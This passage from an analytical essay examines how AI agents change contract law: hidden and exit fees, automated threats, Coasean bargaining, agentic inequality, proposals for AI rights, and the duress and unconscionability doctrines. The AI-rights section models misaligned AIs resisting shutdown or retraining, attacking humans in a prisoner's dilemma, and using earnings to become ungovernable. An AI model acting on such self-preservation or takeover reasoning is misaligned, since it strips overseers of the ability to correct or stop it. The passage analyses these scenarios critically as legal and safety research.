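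In their model, hiding a fee is profitable when enough customers overlook it. Let α be the share of customers who overlook the fee, *F* the most that a seller can charge for it, and *e* the cost to an alert customer of avoiding it. A seller that hides the fee collects an average of α*F* per customer. A seller that discloses it can charge at most *e*, because alert customers would avoid anything higher. Hiding the fee is therefore more profitable when α is greater than *e*/*F*. If a $100 fee costs $10 to avoid, for example, more than 10% of customers must overlook it for hiding it to be more profitable.

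Good AI agents should reduce both the share of customers who overlook the fee (α) and the cost of avoiding it (*e*). These changes have opposite effects on whether sellers profit from hiding the fee. If software cuts the cost of avoiding the fee from $10 to $1, sellers can keep hiding it even when only slightly more than 1% of customers overlook it. Alert customers waste less effort, but the few customers who still have weak agents pay almost $100 more than everyone else.

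Experience may not solve the problem either. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account, but they expect firms to invent new fees and new customers to overlook them.

The companies that supply agents might be better than rival hotels at warning people about fees. They can charge users for help avoiding fees, and they don't lose a room booking when a user becomes aware of them. But this depends on whom the agent serves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry about "shadow principals", such as advertisers and platform owners, who influence an agent without its user noticing. A supplier that takes commission from the hotel has much the same reason as the hotel to keep quiet about fees.

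### Sellers with market power

Gabaix and Laibson also consider sellers that keep some profit because customers prefer certain brands. If each seller in the exit-fee example keeps $30 a customer, the price is $180 with the fee and $230 without it. Everyone pays $30 more than in the original example, but the ban still moves $50 from each strong-agent customer to each weak-agent one. The sellers' profit doesn't change because the ban also applies to their rivals, so customers can't switch to a cheaper seller.

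A monopolist, by contrast, passes on only part of the lost fee revenue, because its customers can choose not to buy. Suppose it has no customers at $400 and gains one for every dollar it cuts from the price. Each customer again costs it $200, and half of them have weak agents and do not foresee the $100 fee they will pay. Its most profitable price is $275 with the fee and $300 without it. Without the fee, it loses an average of $50 per customer and recovers half of that through the higher price. Customers with weak agents save $75, because their total falls from $375 to $300, while those with strong agents pay $25 more. The monopolist's profit falls from $15,625 to $10,000.

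This makes bans on hidden fees more attractive where one seller dominates, although a customer with $170 can't afford the service either way. If every customer valued the service equally, the monopolist would already be charging that full amount and couldn't pass anything on. Wertheimer's case for intervening against monopolists is also based on the idea that they have spare profit to give up, though it concerned high prices rather than hidden fees.

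### Contract terms as signals

In all these examples, somebody loses from the ban. But Aghion and Hermalin's *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (1990) found that a ban can sometimes benefit even the people who would have asked for the banned term.

In one model, an entrepreneur knows whether her project is good and an investor does not. If it is good, she can signal this by promising a large payment if it fails, perhaps including her house. The promise costs her less on average than it would cost someone whose project will probably fail, because she is less likely to have to pay. But once some people make such promises, anyone who refuses looks like a bad risk, so people with good projects stake their houses to avoid that impression. If the law forbids the promise, investors learn nothing from its absence and treat everyone as average.

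Exit fees can work the same way. Suppose each customer who leaves early costs the seller $200. Settled customers, who are 80% of the total, have a 10% chance of leaving early, and unsettled customers have a 20% chance. Customers know which type they are, but the seller doesn't. They mostly leave because they have lost a job, which makes each dollar matter three times as much to them as usual.

A customer who seems unsettled pays $40 extra, which is 20% of $200. A settled customer can do better by offering to pay a $40 exit fee. The seller then expects to lose 10% of the remaining $160, so it adds $16 to the price. The risk of paying the fee is as bad for this customer as losing $12 for certain (10% of three times $40), so the total burden is $28. Unsettled customers gain nothing by copying the offer, because their burden would still be $40 ($16 plus 20% of three times $40).

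Now suppose the law bans exit fees. The average chance of leaving early is 12%, so the seller adds $24 to everyone's price. Settled customers are $4 better off, unsettled customers are $16 better off, and the seller still breaks even.

This result changes under different assumptions. If 60% of customers were unsettled, everyone would pay $32 extra and the settled ones would lose $4. Settled customers would also lose if they were rich enough that a dollar mattered no more to them after losing a job than before, since agreeing to the fee would then be an almost harmless way to signal that they are settled. In this example, the ban helps settled customers only if they are poor enough to fear the fee and have few unsettled customers to subsidise.

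Aghion and Hermalin also give a reason to make such a protection mandatory. If customers could waive it, the settled ones would do so to show that they were settled, and the signalling would start again. A default rule in the tenant's mandate would therefore fail even if no seller insisted on a waiver.

Aghion and Hermalin's argument requires the better-informed party to have bargaining power. Most consumers today have little, because the seller writes the contract and offers it to everyone. Agents that propose terms for their users could make signalling much more common. These agents could also find substitutes for a banned signal, such as offering the seller access to the user's bank records. Aghion and Hermalin left open whether banning only some signals helps. They also ignored the possibility that people who can leave a contract free of charge may leave more often.

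### Discounts that lead to lock-in

An exit fee also keeps customers with a seller they would rather leave. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, reviewed the economics of switching costs and found that sellers tend to offer a bargain first and a "ripoff" later. In the simplest models this does no harm, because if a captive customer will be worth an extra $100, competing sellers cut the initial price by $100. Proposal (b), the $1 fridge with a five-year service contract and a $600 exit fee, could be a bargain of this kind.

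Farrell and Klemperer think markets usually work less well than that. Customers buy too little once the price goes up, and they stay with a supplier when another would serve them better. Sellers with many captive customers may prefer to profit from them rather than compete for new ones, and large rivals find it hard to enter. Switching costs can raise or lower average prices, but Farrell and Klemperer think a rise is more likely.

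People with little cash are especially exposed because the discount comes first and they need it most. The arrangement is in effect a loan, with repayments that depend on what the seller later decides to charge. Agents may make leaving easier by watching for better deals and completing the paperwork, but they cannot remove a $600 exit fee. Stocker and Lehr also point out that an agent's memory of its user could become a reason to stay with one supplier.

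Banning exit fees may not end lock-in. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's *Exit from Contract* argues that loyalty rewards bind customers as strongly as exit penalties and do as much harm. A seller could charge $601 for the fridge and refund $600 after five years. A tenant who left early would lose $600, as under (b), but the tenant with $400 could not afford this version. Their *No Contract?* adds that informed customers already put pressure on sellers over termination fees, whereas competition makes the distortions from loyalty schemes worse. A legislature that banned only the exit fee could leave the tenant with the same lock-in and no discount.

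### When threats pay

Threats raise a different question, because a ban on them takes away no discount. What matters is whether the law makes them unprofitable. Suppose a threat costs *k* to make and yields a payment *t*. With probability *q* the victim recovers the payment, and the person who made the threat then also pays a fine *f*. The threat is profitable if

(1 − *q*)*t* − *qf* > *k*

With a payment of $100, a cost of $5 and no fine, *q* must reach 95% to deter the threat. Making coerced agreements merely voidable is a weak deterrent because the threatener keeps the money if the victim does nothing, and otherwise only has to return it. If victims recover the money half the time, the fine must reach $90 to make the threat unprofitable.

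Automation lowers *k*. A person may need to find a target, write a letter and follow it up, while software can send thousands of messages for almost nothing. If the cost falls to five cents, the figures become:

| Cost of a threat | Recovery rate needed with no fine | Fine needed if 50% recover | Fine needed if 10% recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 95% | $90 | $850 |
| $0.05 | 99.95% | $99.90 | $899.50 |

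When threats become cheap to make, deterring them without a fine requires nearly every victim to recover the money, which no court system is likely to achieve. The fines needed to deter threats rise by much less in proportion, so they remain useful.

The formula assumes that the victim gives in, but many people ignore threats. If each threat costs $5 to make and demands $100, the sender loses money when fewer than one target in 20 pays, even where no law forbids the threats. If each threat costs five cents, the sender breaks even when one target in 2,000 pays. The cost of making threats has probably protected more people than the law of duress has, and automation removes that protection.

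Poorer victims are more attractive targets because they are less likely to sue over $100. If a firm with lawyers recovers the money 90% of the time and a tenant 10% of the time, the same threat brings in an average of $10 from the firm and $90 from the tenant. Suppose each threat costs $5 to make and the fine is paid only when the victim recovers the money. A $6 fine then deters threats against the firm, but deterring threats against the tenant takes a fine of $850. A single fine set for the average victim would leave many tenants unprotected.

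Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found that a threat that is costly to carry out can't extract money if the threatener is free to back down, because the victim expects it to back down. A seller might make its threat credible by programming its agent to disable the appliance automatically after a refusal. If the victim pays, the seller can ask again next month. Paying may also encourage others to make similar threats, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists signals to third parties among the things that often complicate extortion. If thousands of people use the same agent, one payment could reveal how all of them will respond.

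Some threats should not be fined. Shavell's earlier work contrasts extortion with lawful threats, such as a customer's threat to take business elsewhere unless the price comes down. Buyers' agents should be free to make that threat, and cheap automation makes the threat more useful to people who dislike haggling.

### When the seller would really walk away

A court that refuses to enforce an agreement can hurt the person it means to protect. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, consider threats not to deal. If a supplier really will stop deliveries unless it gets a higher price, and the courts won't enforce that price, the supplier stops, even though the buyer may have preferred to pay. Their *Credible Coercion* (2004) allows that relief can help where the threat was a bluff or where the law can deter people from making threats. Proposal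 (a) should fall under the second exception, because the seller has no reason to disable the appliance except to get paid.

Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, replied that courts can do more than enforce a deal or cancel it. If the seller created the buyer's need, courts should refuse to enforce the deal whatever the price, so that nobody profits from creating emergencies. If the need arose naturally, they should refuse only when the price is excessive. In one of his examples, a restaurant loses its electricity on New Year's Eve and the only electrician in town charges $2,000 for a job that normally costs $80. The electrician would stay at home if courts voided every such contract, but if they voided only those above a few hundred dollars, the restaurant could open and the electrician would still earn a good fee.

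A price limit that is too low is dangerous, because nobody will help for less than it costs them. Shavell therefore wants courts to be generous. In one case he describes, a tug operator obtained a promise of $15,000 for towing a barge in danger. The usual rate was $500 to $600 a day, and the court awarded $1,700. High prices also give tug operators a reason to search for ships in trouble. They do less good in (c), where the tenant in a hurry pays $900 for a $500 fridge, because shops don't need to search for tenants who can easily find them.

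If the fridge simply broke, Shavell's approach would allow the sale but cap the price in (c) somewhere above the seller's $450 cost. If the seller had blocked the tenant's agent from reaching other shops, the whole contract should fail. The buyer's wealth also matters. Shavell notes that paying half a boat's value for a rescue is a serious risk to a fisherman who owns little else, while a large hotel chain can absorb a $2,000 repair bill.

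### Cheap bargaining and unequal wealth

AI agents could also make bargaining much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, though they also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase. Mathis, in *Economic Analysis of Law*, describes Coase's theorem as a central tenet of the economic study of law. In its usual form, the theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people will trade those rights until no further trade could benefit both sides. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, has proposed that agents settle many everyday conflicts through this kind of bargaining.

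Even free bargaining leaves people with different amounts of money, and this affects what they will sell. Suppose a company offers to pay for audio recordings from people's kitchens. Two tenants dislike the idea equally, but one has $400 and the other has $40,000. A common assumption in economics is that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling anyone's money benefits them equally. If being recorded lowers satisfaction by *d*, a tenant with wealth *W* will agree for any payment above

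*W*(*eᵈ* − 1)

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. With *d* at 0.05, the poorer tenant will accept $20.51 and the richer one wants $2,050.84. A company willing to pay $100 will record only the poorer tenant.

Giving people a right not to be recorded hardly changes this. If the company had the right to record them, the poorer tenant would pay at most $19.51 to stop it and the richer tenant $1,950.82. The company would still record the poorer tenant and not the richer one. Both outcomes are efficient in Coase's sense, but they differ because of the tenants' wealth, since both tenants dislike being recorded to the same degree.

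The formula omits the cost of bargaining, which used to limit such deals in practice. If negotiating and collecting the recordings had cost $90 a household, the company could have offered at most $10, and the poorer tenant would have refused. Cheap agents make the deal possible, which benefits the tenant by the tenant's own valuation. They also let companies buy from poor households many things that were once not worth asking for.

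Easier bargaining also doesn't help someone who can't wait. Shavell describes Capps, a real estate broker who accepted a much smaller commission than a company owed him because he needed cash at once to save his home from foreclosure. A better negotiator would have helped him only by finding him a loan. Stocker and Lehr add that individual bargaining could replace market prices, and that people with more money and computing power may get the better agents. When a shop posts one price for everyone, it sets that price partly to attract good negotiators, which protects weak negotiators too. They lose that protection if each buyer bargains separately.

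A ban on selling the recordings would cost the poorer tenant up to $79.49, the difference between the $100 the company would pay and the $20.51 the tenant would accept. A minimum price of $80 would leave the tenant better off than a ban if the company still bought at that price. Another $1,000 in savings would raise the lowest price the tenant would accept from $20.51 to $71.78.

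## Proposals to give AI agents wide freedom of contract

Some writers want AI agents to make far more contracts than people make now, including contracts about matters that governments usually regulate. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues for this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In his view, governments restrict things like noise and exhaust fumes mainly because the people affected can't easily find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. He thinks agents could do all of this almost instantly and that, unlike a general rule, a private deal could reflect how much each person minds the noise or fumes.

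### Letting residents charge a truck

Krier imagines a family whose child has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for driving down their street, and the neighbours' agents do the same. The agent of an approaching delivery truck then compares the total with the cost of another route. Suppose there are 40 households, each asks for five cents, and a detour would cost $3. The truck's agent pays $2 and the truck drives through. If the family with the asthmatic child asks for $4, the total rises to $5.95 and the truck takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to the hospital, the agents can waive the charge.

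A ban on trucks would have stopped the first trip, even though that trip benefited the delivery company more than it harmed the residents. Without any rule, the truck would have driven past the child.

The example assumes that residents start with a right to clean air. Krier calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. But in most cities, trucks may use public streets without paying residents. Under that rule, the family would have to pay the truck's operator at least $3 a trip to keep it away, and a family without the money would have to breathe the fumes. A legislature would therefore have to give residents the right to charge trucks before Krier's scheme could work as he describes.

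People also have a reason to exaggerate how much a project bothers them. Krier discusses a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's agreement, so any one of them can hold out for a large payment. He suggests that the homeowners pool their agents. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same amount. Krier thinks nobody would then gain by overstating their minimum. He is right about most of the group, but the homeowner with the highest minimum can raise the payment by overstating it, because everyone must agree and everyone is paid equally.

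His other safeguard is a tax: people who name very high prices would regularly pay a percentage of the price they name. This makes bluffing expensive, but it also charges the most to people with the strongest sincere objections. The family with the asthmatic child might have to understate its objection because it couldn't afford the tax.

### Where the state sets the limits

Krier compares the limits on an agent to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, which the state enforces. No agent may help its user commit fraud, hire a killer or obtain material for a biological weapon. The middle doll is the rules of the company that provides the agent. The company may refuse some tasks, and users who dislike its rules can go to a competitor. The innermost doll is the user's own wishes, which the agent should pursue as a loyal advocate within the law and the company's rules.

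Krier would keep the state. In his view, if the delivery company refuses to pay the fee that its agent accepted, a court must make it pay. The state must also forbid some actions whatever anyone offers, because no price could cover a risk such as a man-made pandemic. Krier would also decide certain local questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money, although the developer in his own example settles that question by paying.

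The outer layer would stop proposal (a), the threat to disable the tenant's other appliance, because existing law protects the tenant's right to use it. For (b) and (c), Krier would rely more on competition. He expects the cost of switching between agent providers to approach zero, so users would soon abandon an agent that served them badly. But switching agents doesn't release a tenant from a $600 exit fee that the old agent accepted.

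Competition also fails if sellers can shut agents out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to give ordinary people help that mostly the wealthy get now, such as negotiating terms and challenging unfair charges. They point out that online platforms can block agents almost at will, often in secret. Under their proposal, anyone who may use a service could normally send an agent to use it, and a platform could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means. To have much effect, such a rule would have to override the platforms' own terms of service, so giving buyers' agents wider freedom of contract would require limiting that of sellers.

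### The farmer who needs cash

Krier accepts that free bargaining can go badly for people who are short of money. His example is a farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now, the same wealth effect that makes a poorer tenant sell kitchen recordings for less. Another of his examples raises the same problem, though he does not say so. A health insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits and offers a lower premium if the customer's own agent will discourage sugary purchases. A customer who struggles to pay the premium is in a weak position to refuse. If nearly everyone else accepts, the ordinary premium may start to seem like a penalty for keeping one's eating habits private.

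He proposes three remedies. Governments or charities could provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as public defenders represent poor defendants. Governments or charities could also issue agent vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which would cover matters such as healthcare choices and legal representation but not parking disputes. Or everyone could receive a basic allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so that no official had to decide which uses were essential.

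A voucher would give the farmer a better negotiator but no cash. The allowance could provide cash if people were free to sell it, but then those who most needed money would sell and end up with the weakest agents. A ban on selling would prevent that, though it is the sort of paternalism Krier designed the allowance to avoid.

Bargaining coalitions look more promising because they change the factory's alternatives. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly joining together to name one price for accepting more pollution. The factory can no longer start by making a deal with the most desperate household. But it could still offer the poorest members quick payments to leave the coalition, so members would have to bind themselves to stay, which would restrict their own freedom to sell. Factories and landlords could form coalitions just as quickly, and competition law would have to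 distinguish theirs from the residents'.

### Whether cheap agents would be equal agents

Krier thinks the inequality will be temporary. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might later cost pennies, and he observes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, are less confident. They define agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or agents of unequal quality or number. A person might have no agent, one that reasons poorly or can't connect to the right databases, or only one when a rival runs hundreds. Companies have reasons to offer cheap basic agents to attract users and to charge extra for better planning, greater reliability and more tools. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems, with inequality continuing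 in the most valuable uses. They cite ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries, which supports Krier on basic access. But OpenAI launched its purchasing wallet only for paying subscribers.

The comparison with phones is partly misleading, because an agent's value in a negotiation depends on the agent it faces, while a phone works equally well whatever phone the other person has. Suppose a tenant spends $1 on computing power to negotiate a lease and the landlord spends $100. If computing becomes 99% cheaper, each dollar buys both of them 100 times as much computing power, so the landlord still has 100 times more than the tenant.

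Falling prices therefore equalise bargaining only if extra computing eventually stops helping. Sharp and colleagues think this could happen for many everyday tasks, where a "good-enough" agent may suffice, and note that adding copies of the same agent brings diminishing returns. This seems likely for a fridge, since any competent agent can look up the usual price, but less likely for the farmer, who needs to work out what the pollution rights are worth to a particular factory. Experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal offer evidence on how much a better agent gains in practice.

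A seller can outspend a buyer on computing even when the purchase is small. No shop would spend $500 on computing to sell one fridge, but a chain that sells a million fridges can spend $1 million on its pricing agent for $1 a sale. A company that supplies agents to a million tenants can also spread its costs. Tenants could then match the chain's spending without each paying much, as long as their supplier really worked for them.

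Access to agents also makes people dependent on them. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few other resources are likely to rely on agents most, so a poor agent or an interrupted service would hurt them most. A voucher that pays for an agent does not reduce this risk unless it also pays for a replacement when the agent fails.

Readers of the Cosmos Institute's blog, which published Krier's essay, raised further objections. One feared that people with stronger agents would cheat the payment system or bribe its enforcers, and that agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do. Krier proposes automated auditing against corruption, but that helps only if the auditor is as capable as the agent it audits. Another reader argued that some of the effort involved in bargaining is useful. A tailored job application used to show that the applicant was interested because it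 took effort to write, but it shows much less now that AI can produce hundreds. An agent's statement that its user badly wants quiet would take similarly little effort to make.

### AIs as parties in their own right

Krier's agents all act for somebody else, but *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting some future AIs make contracts for themselves, own property and sue. The proposal concerns AIs that are at least as capable as people and have long-term goals that differ from what people want. The argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether such AIs are conscious.

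Under current law an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds that the AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it.

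| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

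A treaty wouldn't solve this, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it. A legal right not to be shut down might help under these figures. Humans would treat AIs somewhat better to avoid the penalty, so an AI that obeyed would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans would keep 3,500. But the right works by taking value from humans, and it fails if there is too little to share. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, because AIs must receive at least 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile and humans must keep at least 3,000 or they would do better leaving the AIs alone.

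Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade as the solution, but trade is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. Without courts, a buyer and seller who both keep their word each get a payoff of 3, but if one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Neither trusts the other, so they make no deal and each gets 1. If a court can award damages, cheating yields only 2, so both keep their word.

With freedom of contract, an AI could sell a vaccine in exchange for computing power one month and sell something else the next. An attack would end all such trade. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

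The model leaves out discounting, the usual assumption that later gains are worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals. With their figures, that is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from attacking. The figures are illustrative, and larger deals would make peace easier to sustain. But patience matters more than the article suggests, and nobody knows how patient such an AI would be.

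Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that there must also be no known final deal, since a side that knew trade was about to end would have less to lose by attacking. Even with trade, peace is never the only stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked should still attack first. Granting rights early is therefore partly meant to show AIs that humans intend to trade.

### What people could sell to a more capable AI

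Trade keeps the peace between people and AIs only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that people could still have something to offer. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. An accountant who takes an hour charges $300, so hiring him makes sense even though he is slower. An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable.

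An AI's incentive to trade with people depends on which resource it is short of. If it lacks specialised chips, which people don't need to survive, it gains by hiring people to save chip time. If it lacks energy, which people also use, Salib and Goldstein concede that it might do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also does little to determine how the two sides divide the gain. The lawyer would pay anything up to $500, but if a million accountants wanted the job, the fee would fall close to the least any of them would accept. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy by trading with AIs, though they don't promise it. If a few AIs could hire from billions of people who need work, they could pay much less than Salib and Goldstein's model of equal gains implies.

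### The contracts and rights they would withhold

Salib and Goldstein think rights make a difference mainly for moderately powerful AIs, because people can control weaker ones anyway, and an AI strong enough to defeat humans without losses has no reason to trade. Their main worry about their proposal is that a moderately powerful AI would use its earnings to become unbeatable.

They would therefore deny AIs some rights that people have. An AI would have no right to improve itself, because it might do so very fast, and no right to reproduce, because copying software is so easy that AIs could soon outnumber people. It would have no general right to privacy, since it could develop dangerous abilities in secret. They make no firm recommendation on voting and other political rights.

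Some kinds of purchase could also be banned. An earlier summary, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), suggested that the law could forbid AIs to buy weapons, improve their own cognitive architecture or run influence campaigns. The later article adds a possible ban on getting better at tasks where people still have an advantage.

Sales of computing power are hard to regulate because computing power is what an AI would most want in exchange for its work, and also what it needs to improve itself. A seller can't easily tell whether an AI plans to use it for self-improvement, so a limit on sales alone would block either too much or too little. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might have to log how they use computing power and share copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the AI towards becoming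 ungovernable, even if it had harmed nobody yet. AIs would need to own property for this to work, because penalties wouldn't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted anyway.

Among other rights, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to sue over their own destruction, which bears directly on coercion. They observe that if people could destroy AIs at will, their offers would look more like threats than bargains. But if a threat means proposing to take away something the other party is legally entitled to keep, "work for us or we delete you" is not a threat while the AI remains property. It would become one if the AI had a right to sue over its destruction.

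These limits are meant to prevent a takeover, so an AI could respect all of them and still sell a vaccine to a poor village at ten times the usual price. Salib and Goldstein defend contracts on the ground that each one leaves both sides better off, but that is equally true of the $900 fridge in (c). Their argument supports letting AIs trade, but it doesn't settle what the law should do about unfair prices or costly exits.

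### AI bargaining power and human dependence

AIs may come to rely on contracts and courts long before any legislature makes them legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) calls such agents "consumers of law" and describes a start-up whose founder leaves most of the work to AI agents. One buys market data, another negotiates a licence and a confidentiality agreement, and a third completes a deal with investors. If the data never arrives, the first agent has reason to demand a refund or sue. It can't sue in its own name, but it could get help from a person, and agents can already hire people through websites.

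Kolt warns that granting AIs private-law rights could backfire. Legislatures gave companies legal personality because it was useful, and some companies grew powerful enough to shape the law for antisocial ends. AIs that can own property and make contracts could do the same. Salib and Goldstein suggest a ban on influence campaigns, which would address part of this risk, but AIs may also help to write and enforce laws, including those that govern them.

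He also doubts that penalties would deter AIs, whose motives may differ greatly from those of people or companies. Salib and Goldstein reasonably answer that an AI with almost any long-term goal needs resources and will dislike losing them. This answer is weaker for an AI that expects to gain more by breaking the law than any court can take away.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein. It proposes that AIs own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, and that these rights be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. An AI could then presumably never sell itself, much as Mill held that people may not sell themselves into slavery. These rights would also make it harder for people to switch the AI off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the fear that AI rights would outlaw shutdown in an emergency, arguing that a legal system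 could recognise such rights and still permit shutdown at least as safely as one that treats AIs as objects.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite and override AIs' rights if an AI did something frightening enough. This is reassuring, but AIs will put less trust in rights that people can easily take back. The reassurance also becomes less convincing as trade grows. The peace they describe depends on each side needing the other, and the side that needs the other less can dictate terms. If people depended on AIs for medicines while AIs depended on people only for server maintenance, AIs could raise the price of medicine a long way before anyone dared to stop trading.

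## How courts' tests for coercion and unfairness apply to software

Courts have tests for bargains in which one side could dictate terms to the other. Judges developed these tests for people, so most depend on what somebody knew, feared or intended. When AI agents do the bargaining, their owners may not know about a deal until afterwards, and the law doesn't treat the agents as having minds. Some of the tests still work for these deals, but others fail or give odd results.

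### Duress

In English law, a party can cancel a contract for economic duress if the other side applied illegitimate pressure, the pressure caused the agreement, and there was no reasonable alternative to giving in. A threat to do something unlawful normally counts as illegitimate. The seller in (a) threatens to disable an appliance it has no right to touch, so a court could find the pressure illegitimate without knowing what anyone at the seller intended.

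Causation may be easier to prove for software than for people, because an expert could rerun the tenant's agent through the same negotiation without the threat and see whether it still paid $900. The expert would need the version of the software that made the deal, and would have to repeat the test many times because agents vary from run to run. A court would also have to decide whether to count alternatives that the tenant had but the agent had no information about, such as a spare heater in a cupboard.

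Threats to do something lawful are much harder to challenge, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) shows. Times Travel was a small family-owned agency that sold little except tickets on Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), then the only airline flying direct between Britain and Pakistan. Several travel agents claimed that PIA owed them commission. In September 2012 PIA cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60 and gave notice to end its contract, as it was entitled to do. It then offered a new contract under which Times Travel gave up its claims. A director asked to take the draft away for legal advice, but PIA refused. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

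All five judges held Times Travel to the new contract. Lord Hodge, with whom three of the others agreed, accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but he found only two situations in which English courts had given a remedy for it. In the first, somebody demands a benefit by threatening to report a crime by the victim or a close relative of the victim. In the second, somebody facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into dropping it. For example, shipowners promised a vessel to one customer and then hired it out to another. They assured the first customer that they would find a replacement and pay for any loss. Once it was too late for the customer to look elsewhere, they refused to supply the replacement unless the customer waived its claims. PIA had only used its monopoly power, and Lord Hodge pointed out that English law has no general doctrine of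 unequal bargaining power.

Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a different test. He would treat a demand as illegitimate if the party making it had deliberately increased the other side's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe it was owed what it claimed, or that it had a defence to the claim it wanted dropped. Times Travel lost on this test because PIA genuinely believed it didn't owe the commission.

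Lord Burrows's and Lord Hodge's tests both assume that a person is behind the threat. Suppose a seller's AI agent lawfully halts a tenant's repairs and will resume them only if the tenant drops a valid refund claim. If no employee has heard of the claim, nobody at the seller believes there is a defence to it, but nobody is being dishonest either. It is unclear which of these facts would matter under Lord Burrows's test. Lord Hodge's test is easier to apply if the agent also gave false assurances, because they will be in the transcript. Even then, a judge may hesitate to call a program's conduct reprehensible.

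American courts may be more willing to help the victim of a threat. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a threat is also improper if it breaches a duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim. American sales law defines good faith partly by reasonable commercial standards, which a court can apply without finding out what anybody believed.

*Times Travel* would be relevant to a tenant who fell behind on the rent for an appliance, if the lease allowed the owner to switch it off. Lord Hodge was most cautious about deals between businesses, so a tenant might have a stronger claim of duress than a travel agency. But heavy dependence on the other party is not enough to establish duress, so the doctrine offers little protection against agreements that create dependence, even when it is complete.

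### Undue influence

Undue influence covers pressure too subtle to be a threat. The claimant must typically show that the other party gained influence through a relationship of trust and took unfair advantage of it. Scholz, in *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age*, suggests that the doctrine could protect a consumer who deals with a seller's learning algorithm, since the algorithm has far more processing power and may know the consumer's particular weaknesses. That would stretch the doctrine a long way, because shoppers don't usually expect a seller's software to look after their interests, and a seller can know a great deal about them without having their trust.

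People do trust their own agents. If the tenant's agent recommends (b) because the seller pays the agent's provider a commission, the tenant is much more like the people the doctrine normally protects. The provider is abusing the tenant's trust, but that abuse may also undo the sale. *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) concerned wives who had guaranteed their husbands' debts to banks. The House of Lords held that if a husband had improperly pressed his wife to sign, the bank could not enforce the guarantee unless it had taken reasonable steps to see that she understood it. A seller that pays the buyer's adviser knows more about the conflict of interest than most of those banks did.

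Undue influence is little use when a seller's agent manipulates the tenant's agent directly, because nobody has then abused a person's trust.

### Unconscionability

The leading American case on unconscionability is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams was supporting herself and seven children on a government allowance of $218 a month. From 1957 she bought furniture and other household goods on instalments from a store in Washington, DC. The store's printed form described each purchase as a lease, under which the store owned the item until she had paid for it. In April 1962, when she still owed $164, she bought a stereo for $514.95. The store had written her allowance and her social worker's name on the back of the contract. She soon missed a payment, and the store sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

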